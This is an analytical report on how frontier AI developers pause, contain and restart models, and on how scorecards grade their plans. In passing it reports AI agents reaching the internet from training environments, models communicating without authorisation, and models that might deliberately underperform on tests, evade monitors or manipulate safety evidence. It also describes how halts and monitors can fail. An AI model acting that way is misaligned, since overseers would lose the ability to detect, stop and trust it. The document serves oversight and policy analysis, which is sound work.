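The companies respond that governments should coordinate the slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, not companies acting alone. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a general pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted the industry to slow down,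 and outlined legislation that would require it to.

Events in 2026 weakened the strongest form of the argument, that no company can afford to stop by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a matter of weeks that summer. On November 30 Anthropic announced another delay, which pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. These delays show that one company can pause briefly, but six weeks is much shorter than some safeguards would take to build.

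Anthropic is more cautious about longer pauses. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model helps build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

### Whether the early thresholds were too vague

Good evidence supports Anthropic's complaint about thresholds, including its own later difficulties. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined the threshold for automated AI research as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.1, of April 2, 2026, clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 (2026), effective July 8, added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult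 to operationalize".

On November 10 Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had shown. The July change had made the threshold harder to meet, so the declaration is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't rewriting the definition simply to stay below it.

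Meeting the threshold didn't trigger an automatic halt. Anthropic's plans for that point include ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic might also have to delay under the competitor-dependent commitments, since it uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. But Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models or when Anthropic expects them, so outsiders can't tell whether such a model is imminent, let alone whether Anthropic has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind.

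Vague thresholds are a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to drop the promise to stop. A company can promise to treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says it did so under its old policy by adding safeguards when it was unsure. This is harder when the company cannot put the required safeguards in place, because caution would then mean stopping for a long time on uncertain evidence, a commitment Anthropic has given up.

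### The argument that the frameworks are overconfident

Collman and colleagues make a more basic criticism that would apply even to a firm promise. Their 2025 essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

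Collman and colleagues argue that a framework built on thresholds can fail unnoticed in two ways. The company may leave a danger off its list, or its tests may miss an ability the model has. A test shows only the least a model can do, because someone may later get more out of it, and a capable model might deliberately do badly. With either failure, the company never reaches its own trigger for pausing, so its promise to pause does not help.

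Collman and colleagues add words to companies' statements to mark claims as beliefs. For example, they insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

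They accept the objection that a number for unknown dangers would be little more than a guess, but reply that other people can criticise and improve a published guess. They think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it now. Readers who find that too pessimistic can still accept the point about missed dangers, though they might tolerate more risk before stopping.

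Anthropic's current policy addresses some of this criticism. The company now admits that its tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to assess overall risk, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and get outside review in some circumstances. It also recommends that developers of the most advanced systems consider whether an AI has manipulated the safety evidence. But Anthropic commits itself to less than before. The policy doesn't name a level of risk at which the company must stop, and it doesn't require a probability, even though Anthropic's website describes the risk reports as quantifying risk.

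OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out a critical capability. That is closer to what Collman and colleagues want, since OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution. But this was one case, and OpenAI may not write the principle into its new framework.

### What "may consider" tells an outsider

After the February rewrite, readers asked Anthropic to clarify some of its language, and one of the changes in version 3.1 concerned pauses. Anthropic summarizes the change by saying it "may consider pausing development or deployment" even where none of its competitor-dependent commitments applies. On its website, it says it remains "free to" pause. In the policy now in force, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

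An outsider can infer from any of these phrases that Anthropic hasn't ruled out a pause and that its policy allows one, but not how likely a pause is, what would cause it, how long it would last or whether the company has prepared for it. An outsider could have said that Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise if they had learned that a model had crossed a threshold, that the safeguards weren't ready and that training was continuing. But a company can keep a promise to "strongly consider" pausing by considering it in a private meeting, even if it then decides not to pause.

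Firm wording is useful even if the company can revise it, because the revision is public. Critics could object in February 2026 because Anthropic had to delete a firm promise to pause. If Anthropic only promises to consider a pause and then decides against it, outsiders may see no sign of that decision.

A company may also pause even if its promise to do so is weakly worded. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) took the company's prospectus to mean that, apart from hosting embedded evaluators, it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. Amodei described the delay as proactive rather than a response to an incident.

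Anthropic gave a date for that delay but published no standard for deciding whether to extend it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic extends the delay, but they won't know what would have satisfied it. In the same essay, Amodei makes the sweeping promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but whether that condition is met depends only on the company's own judgment.

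Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, responded to the summer's pauses by calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as opposed to "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). To meet that standard, a pause commitment would at least have to name an observable trigger, specify whether the company would stop training or only releases, and give an outsider enough access to confirm the pause.

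## Published procedures for responding to an incident

When an agent gets past a company's safeguards, staff need to know how to judge the severity, who may stop the agent, whom to tell and when it may run again. A pause commitment covers a different case, in which the safeguards aren't ready. Companies have published less about incident response than about their thresholds. OpenAI gives the clearest account of the whole process, but it is a summary of a separate plan.

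### The US government's checklist

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers a recent standard for comparison. Its authors are the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They recommend ten voluntary practices to companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The practices fall into five stages:

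- prepare: limit what agents can reach, write down the intended response to particular scenarios, agree on how to score severity, and hold drills
- detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work
- respond: preserve the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity
- recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work
- report: tell the affected parties, the government and the public

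The checklist is for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security. The agencies also want companies to track near misses. Actions that an attacker directs don't count as control incidents, so a company that followed every practice would still need a plan for misuse by customers.

The agencies want each company to score the severity of its incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could follow the checklist and still rate the same incident very differently. The checklist came out in October 2026, after several of the company documents it can help assess, so a gap in one of those documents doesn't mean the company broke a promise.

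### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI learns of a possible incident. The warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's services.
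2. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.
3. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact. If necessary, they also act to limit and contain the incident.
4. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes. It may also hold a retrospective to record what it learned.
5. OpenAI checks whether it has to report the incident by law, or whether it should tell anyone else. If the law requires a report, it gathers the information and sends it to the authorities by the deadline.

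The first step is realistic because it doesn't assume that OpenAI's own monitors will catch everything. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act, which apparently didn't happen in one case at OpenAI. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US House, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by its models as early as late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI published the framework, which lists employee escalation as one of its warning channels, around the same time.

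The second step depends on severity levels that the framework doesn't define or match to responses. An outsider can't tell, for instance, whether the developer would contact an executive outside working hours or wait until the next working day if an agent sent one unauthorised message.

Before approving a model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Those conditions would make good triggers. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a model's risks because the model couldn't reach the internet, it should reconsider that decision immediately on evidence that the model had reached it. OpenAI's framework gives no examples of such conditions and doesn't connect them to the incident response plan.

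The framework also leaves unclear who has the authority to act during an incident. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, responsible for the EU's code of practice. For decisions about deployment, it refers readers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its internal safety group, and a board committee provides oversight. That arrangement suits a planned release, when leaders have time to consider a recommendation. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical overnight emergency, the security team's leader already had permission to shut the model down. OpenAI may well have given someone similar authority, but the framework doesn't mention it.

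The framework's risk assessments cover models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. OpenAI says the incident response plan is broader but does not specify whether it covers a model still in training. The US agencies wrote their checklist specifically for training and testing.

Monitoring may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI sorts loss-of-control risks into three tiers, which it calls exploratory. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. For a model in the third tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. A plan for such a model would have to rely more on the other sources of warning, such as an outside company noticing an intruder. These warnings often come only after the model has acted.

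### What the 35-second halt covers

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks research jobs, including running agents for training and testing and using models to process data. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a job. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying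 to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This design, which engineers call failing closed, prevents an agent or an intruder from keeping a job running by disabling the mechanism that stops it. Gruetzemacher recommends the same design for circuit breakers. According to 凤凰网, this protection covered all research jobs involving frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

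This design is easier for OpenAI to use in research than in its public services, because a false alarm during research may waste an expensive training run but doesn't interrupt a service that customers such as hospitals rely on. OpenAI handles customer-facing models separately, through a more centralised system with its own means of withdrawing a model, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them.

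The figure also leaves out the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do. For example, if a monitor alerts an employee who takes 20 minutes to read the evidence and decide, the halt accounts for less than 3% of the total time. To judge the plan, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor misses a problem, which problems it is allowed to stop by itself, and how quickly people respond to its alerts.

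A case from September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, illustrates why the parts of a response need to be measured separately. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, about 257 times as long as the new halt takes. A faster halt would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after someone had decided to stop the agent.

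Stopping a model's output doesn't undo its earlier actions, such as sending an email, and an ordinary program that an agent has started on another machine may keep running without the model. Control Room also can't refuse requests from a copy of the model running on computers that don't check with Control Room. The US agencies single out this danger and advise companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

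Still, the claim is valuable because it is specific enough to test, unlike most of the other published promises. An assessor could choose a running research job, order a halt and time how long the model kept producing output. The assessor could also switch off Control Room in a controlled test to see whether the jobs stopped.

### When OpenAI may start again

A company can justify shutting down a model on suspicion, but before restarting it, the company should know what went wrong and have good reason to think the repair works.

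OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

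Safety cases could set a clear condition for restarting a training run. If the safety case relied on a barrier that the model then got past, the case would have failed, and OpenAI would need a new one before continuing. But OpenAI said it was building towards full safety cases, and admitted that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Without a published standard for what the evidence must show, outsiders can't tell how demanding the condition would be.

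By November 18, OpenAI had made safety cases part of a wider process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This trigger is unusually clear because nobody has to decide whether the model had a good reason to be online.

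The staged reviews also let a developer return a model to an earlier stage. For example, a model that behaves badly when employees use it could go back to research, where it has less access, and have to pass the review again before more people can use it.

OpenAI took similar steps before it introduced the staged process. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that tests before deployment had missed, by a model built for long tasks that a limited group was using internally. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It also gave users more visibility and control, then restored limited access.

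A month later, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In both cases the company made restarting conditional on specific repairs, which is much better than waiting a few weeks. But it announced the repairs after the failure. If OpenAI published its restart conditions in advance, outsiders could check whether it had weakened them under pressure to resume.

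### Anthropic's procedures

Anthropic's published commitments were once closer to an ordinary contingency plan. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and to run exercises on them. The scenarios included a model reaching a threshold that required a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe failure of a released model's safeguards. If safeguards failed, Anthropic might restrict access to the model if nothing else could control the danger.

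The same version had a more detailed procedure for a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some answers, switching users to a less capable model for certain subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It could restore a withdrawn model once the required safeguards were in place.

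That procedure had a trigger, decision-makers, a range of actions and a condition for restarting. It was weak as an emergency plan because the trigger was a finding about what a model could do, and an agent can cause an incident without crossing any capability threshold if somebody has given it too much access.

In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the earlier policy. However it is worded, a promise to hold exercises is only modest evidence that staff are ready. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic reported when it last held an exercise, how long the participants took to act and what it changed afterwards.

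Several plans in version 3.4 would help with detection and investigation. Anthropic intends to use AI to search its records of AI development for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. After an incident, investigators could use the records to see what an agent had accessed or changed. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. These recommendations would help governments prepare, but the plan doesn't describe how Anthropic itself would respond.

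Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate compliance frameworks. It published its California framework in December 2025 and said it covers, among other things, how the company responds to safety incidents.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in its section on misalignment, that a catastrophe is unlikely. Misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. One step in the argument is that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knows about, or that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic rates successful mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both unknown and present throughout a model's behaviour.

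The report treats reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. If an agent damages a database, staff may be able to restore a backup, but they can't undo a leak of model weights. Anthropic therefore has to address irreversible harm mostly through measures that prevent it or stop it in progress.

Anthropic's report divides its safeguards into asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after a model has acted, and blocking interventions. The blocking interventions include protection for model weights, restricted environments, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that can block an action during internal use. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally. These measures show a serious attempt to catch and limit misbehaviour, but the strength of the report's argument depends on how well they work. Responses that rely on asynchronous monitoring can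 start only after some delay.

The August report also disclosed failures that Anthropic had missed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that bioweapon filters had been missing from platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that this had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February report hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk, so it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

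Anthropic publicly corrected an earlier safety claim and became less confident in its other claims, which is how a company ought to learn from an incident. Its detection was less reassuring, since the gap was still open when it published its February report. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to confirm another failure on the same platforms, which supports the US agencies' advice to set up a channel for outside reports.

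Anthropic has notified the US government of incidents that it judged to have minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude, its AI model, took actions it shouldn't have, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

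One good notification doesn't establish a rule for later incidents. In its letter, the Office of Representative Casar raised the subject of Anthropic's internal protocols for when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to affected parties and the government. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that legal reporting duties have important gaps, so they only partly settle when incidents must be escalated and reported.

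### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. The response procedures that Google DeepMind and Meta have published mostly begin with a test result.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses the term "response plan" for what the company will do when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. The plan can include pausing release or further development until adequate safeguards exist. The company also aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. These measures would also be useful after an incident, but the framework doesn't set out how staff would stop an agent that was already misbehaving. Google's AI Control Roadmap deals more generally with overseeing AI agents that may not be trustworthy.

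Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. If a model reached the critical risk level, Meta would stop work on it, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect it against theft. If a model reached the high level, Meta would keep it within a research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. These restrictions could contain a dangerous model if Meta discovered the danger before publishing the weights. That version of the framework didn't cover loss of control, but Meta has since added it.

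xAI, by contrast, described a response to an emergency already under way. Its draft framework, also from February 2025, listed steps it would take on learning of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, explicitly including loss of control. It would immediately notify law enforcement and other agencies that could help. If someone was using its systems in the event, it would cut off the accounts involved. If leaving a system running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down completely until it had a more targeted response. Afterwards it would examine what had gone wrong, including any faults in its safety culture.

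xAI's few sentences cover more of an emergency than some much longer frameworks do, but the plan lacks detail. xAI didn't specify who would decide that a threat was imminent or how quickly it could shut a system down, and it offered the steps only as examples. It might also have a targeted response ready before it understood the cause, and having that response would be a weak reason to switch the system back on.

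### The procedures side by side

The table covers only the documents named in its first column. "Not published" means those documents don't give the item for the kind of event in the trigger column. The company may still have a procedure in an internal plan or another document.

| Company and document | Trigger | Decision-maker | Available actions | Notification | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
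| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | An event that staff classify as an AI safety incident; criteria not published | Not published | Mitigate and contain; specific actions not published | Authorities if the law requires it; others if advisable | Not published |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for temporary measures | Block answers, downgrade or withdraw the model, isolate or delete weights | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and a US government body | Required safeguards in place |
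| Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 | Tests show a model nearing or reaching a dangerous capability | A corporate governance body, for general release | Add safeguards; hold release or development | Governments, if the risk to the public is serious and unmitigated | Adequate safeguards |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | A model reaches the high or critical level | A leadership team, for release | Withhold the model, restrict access or stop development | Not published | Safeguards reduce the risk |
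| xAI, draft framework of February 2025 | Imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Not published | Cut off accounts or shut down the system | Law enforcement and other relevant agencies | A more targeted response is ready |

According to OpenAI's later documents, Control Room can halt research jobs, and automated monitors can pause some of them without waiting for a person. OpenAI also wants safety documentation in place before frontier training continues.

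Only the OpenAI and xAI rows begin with an actual emergency, and they are the only two with no published decision-maker. The other companies name people or bodies to decide on safeguards and releases, and they can usually schedule those decisions. An agent that has escaped control may not leave time for a meeting.

The need to keep alarms secret explains some of the gaps. But companies could publish a rule that the head of the overnight security team may shut down a model without calling the chief executive, or that someone outside the team responsible must approve the restart, without revealing how their alarms work. Knowing these rules would help an attacker very little.

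## Scoring the plans from public documents

Few outsiders have time to read and compare every developer's policies, so several groups read them and publish scores. Anthropic ranks first or ties for first on three of these scorecards, but one of the three gave its containment plan a zero. These results are compatible because the scorecards measure different things. The scorecards rely mostly on what companies have written, and none tests what a company would do in an emergency.

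### How the scorecards work

Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, produced the narrowest scorecard. Its co-founder Steven Adler is a former OpenAI employee who called for verifiable pacing. In August 2026, two scorers independently graded five American companies on six practices: logging, monitor efficacy, gated actions, circuit breaking, third-party review and a containment plan. Scores range from 0 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented). The scorers used only public evidence, up to August 18.

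The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. It comes out twice a year, and the summer edition covers nine companies, including three from China and one from France. A panel of outside experts grades them in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3. The domains include current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety (keeping control of AI far more capable than people).

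*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades only the frameworks themselves. It scores 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

| Scorecard | Companies | Criteria | Highest overall | Lowest overall |
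|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelight, August 2026 | 5 | 6 practices | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2.50 out of 5 | Meta, 0.67 |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) | Mistral (F) |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |

Companies often rewrite their documents, so none of the scores is a good guide to what they have published since the scoring. The December 2025 paper came out before Anthropic replaced its whole policy in February. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence six days after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, and before the incidents of that summer. Guidelight's scorers could consider the July incident at OpenAI and Anthropic's August risk report, but not Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November.

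### Guidelight's containment scores

Guidelight scored each company's containment plan by looking for a public account of how the company would handle a model that had escaped its control. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5. The last column of this table gives each company's average for the other five practices, assuming the overall score is a simple average of all six. The published figures fit that assumption. For example, 0.83 is five points divided by six.

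| Company | Overall score | Containment plan | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.50 (C+) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Google | 1.50 (D+) | 2 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 0.83 (D-) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 2.50 (C+) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Meta | 0.67 (F) | 0 | 0.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place overall, but some coverage mixed up the two kinds of score. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026), an article on a small technology site, points out that people were widely repeating OpenAI's 3 out of 5 as the overall result, with Anthropic and Meta at the bottom.

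The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI depends on counting all six practices equally. Anthropic is well ahead on the other five, but its zero for containment brings it level with OpenAI. If the containment plan counted for more than a sixth of the total, OpenAI would lead. If it counted for half, OpenAI would score 2.7, Google 1.7 and Anthropic 1.5. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the containment score is more useful than the overall grade to someone who mainly wants to know what happens after an escape.

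One can also argue against averaging the scores at all, because a high score for logging can't make up for having no way to respond. Good logs help a company find out what an agent did, but they don't stop it. But Guidelight's containment score covers only part of what a contingency plan needs. Guidelight presumably credits detection under logging and monitor efficacy, and automatic halts under circuit breaking. Anthropic's zero for containment therefore doesn't mean that Guidelight found nothing in the company's documents that would help in an emergency.

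Digital Matters mentions one specific criticism of Anthropic, that its August risk report doesn't list limiting deployment as a response to a misalignment incident. This is a fair criticism of the report, but Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, did have a procedure for restricting or withdrawing a model. A scorer who read that policy might well have given Anthropic more than zero, even if its staff would have responded to an emergency in the same way in both years.

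OpenAI's 3 was the highest score, but the summary of its incident response plan that was public in August left out the severity levels, who had authority to act, and the conditions for restarting. The five companies averaged 1.2 out of 5 for containment, compared with about 1.7 for the other practices. By this measure, companies have explained containment even less well than the other practices, which also scored low.

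### What a broad grade hides

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each in the summer of 2026, Axios reported. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The institute's previous index, *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave them 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, which is surely too small a difference to mean anything when the scores depend on expert judgement.

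Changes in rank can be just as misleading. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December, only 0.07 points separated the two, and all five companies from fourth place to eighth were within 0.19 points, so Meta could have moved up two places with a very small improvement. The change at xAI was more serious, since its grade fell from a D to an F.

Anthropic led five of the six domains in the summer edition. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment, for its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Much of the index has little to do with emergencies. For example, the reviewers noted a growing concern that companies which had once banned military uses of their models were now seeking defence contracts. That may justify a lower score, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a company could stop a runaway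 agent.

Existential safety is the domain closest to loss of control, and companies have scored worst in it. In the December edition, they all got Ds and Fs. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies trying to build superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely, and that the reviewers found this "kind of jarring".

A company with such a bad mark could still come first. If the six domains count equally and a D is worth one point, Anthropic must have averaged at least 3 points, a B, in the other five to reach its overall score of 2.67 in December. Its strong marks elsewhere make the weak one hard to see in that score, as also happens in Guidelight's average.

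A low grade for existential safety doesn't mean that a company's containment plan is weak, though. A company might have no idea how to control a superintelligent system and still be good at shutting down a misbehaving coding agent today. It could also have a thoughtful research programme on superintelligence but nobody ready to respond when an alarm goes off.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also looked for something nearer to a containment plan. Its *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) recorded whether each company had published a "control plan", which here mostly means a plan for restraining a model that might not be trustworthy. It found none for Anthropic. The nearest thing was a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy that, once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, the company would make a case that the risks from misaligned models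 were acceptably low. Google DeepMind had an early sketch without technical details, and DeepSeek had nothing public. Anthropic led the next two editions of the index, so Guidelight wasn't the first to find this gap in the documents of a company with good overall marks.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria, which makes a single weakness even easier to miss in the overall score. If all the criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5% of the total, and a company could score zero on one without much effect on its rank. The overall scores are still low, with a median of 18%. According to the paper, this may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power, but companies could already do better.

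Its most useful finding is that the commitments are worded so vaguely that readers can't easily predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned responses are adequate, or check later whether it did what it promised. This limits every scorecard that relies on the same documents. A scorer can decide whether to give a company credit for promising "appropriate action", but can't tell from the promise what that action would be.

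Anthropic's three first places all rest largely on the company's own public writing, so they aren't three independent findings. Anthropic publishes long policies and risk reports, which give scorers more to reward. It may also be better prepared than its competitors, but it would probably score near the top even if it were only better at explaining itself.

### The people doing the grading

Guidelight's founders used to work at OpenAI, which could make them harsher on the company or more inclined to trust it. They may also know its documents better than those of its competitors. OpenAI's first place for containment suggests they don't hold a grudge, but it doesn't rule out the other possibilities. Guidelight also promotes AI standards, which gives it some reason to find that companies aren't meeting them.

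The Future of Life Institute openly aims to change what companies do. It says that competition may reward profits over safety, and that the index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The National (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that promotes accountability and regulation for technology companies. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Hamza Chaudhry, the institute's head of AI and national security, criticised how the company had presented it, comparing OpenAI to a chemical company announcing that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilt into the surrounding community. Campaigners can still grade companies fairly, but they are likely to choose demanding standards.

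These interests affect the choice of questions and the harshness of the marks more than the basic facts. Anyone can open Anthropic's August report and look for a passage on limiting deployment, but it is much harder to check whether the lack of one deserves a 0 or a 1. Using two scorers reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but it doesn't help if the scale measures the wrong thing.

### What a score can show about readiness

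A containment score could reflect how much a company has disclosed, how well it writes, and how ready it is. Guidelight's scale is worded as if it measured readiness, since 0 stands for "not implemented", but its evidence is about disclosure. Digital Matters notes that Guidelight is clear that a low score means it found no published documentation, not that it has confirmed a company lacks internal controls. Several companies said they had measures they hadn't made public.

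Unpublished plans can be awkward to grade. In an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025), one company said in a survey that it had several mechanisms for containing safety incidents quickly, but it hadn't published a formal plan. Giving it full credit would reward any company willing to make the same claim, while giving it none would treat a company that had prepared in private like one that had done nothing. The survey at least let companies describe unpublished work, although only five of the eight in that edition answered it.

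A well-written plan can make a company look better prepared than it is. Suppose a company publishes a 30-page containment plan, written by a consultant, with clear triggers, named roles and a list of actions. Nobody on the night shift has read it, and the shutdown command stopped working after a software update. A competitor has published nothing, but its engineers practise stopping agents every month. Any scorecard based on public documents would rank the first company higher.

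The absence of a published plan is weaker evidence of poor preparation when more well-prepared developers choose not to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are well prepared, and that 80% of these publish a plan, compared with 40% of the rest. A developer that publishes then has a 67% chance of being well prepared, and one that doesn't has a 25% chance. But if security concerns stop half of the well-prepared developers from publishing, the chances become 56% and 45%, and publication is only weak evidence that a developer is well prepared.

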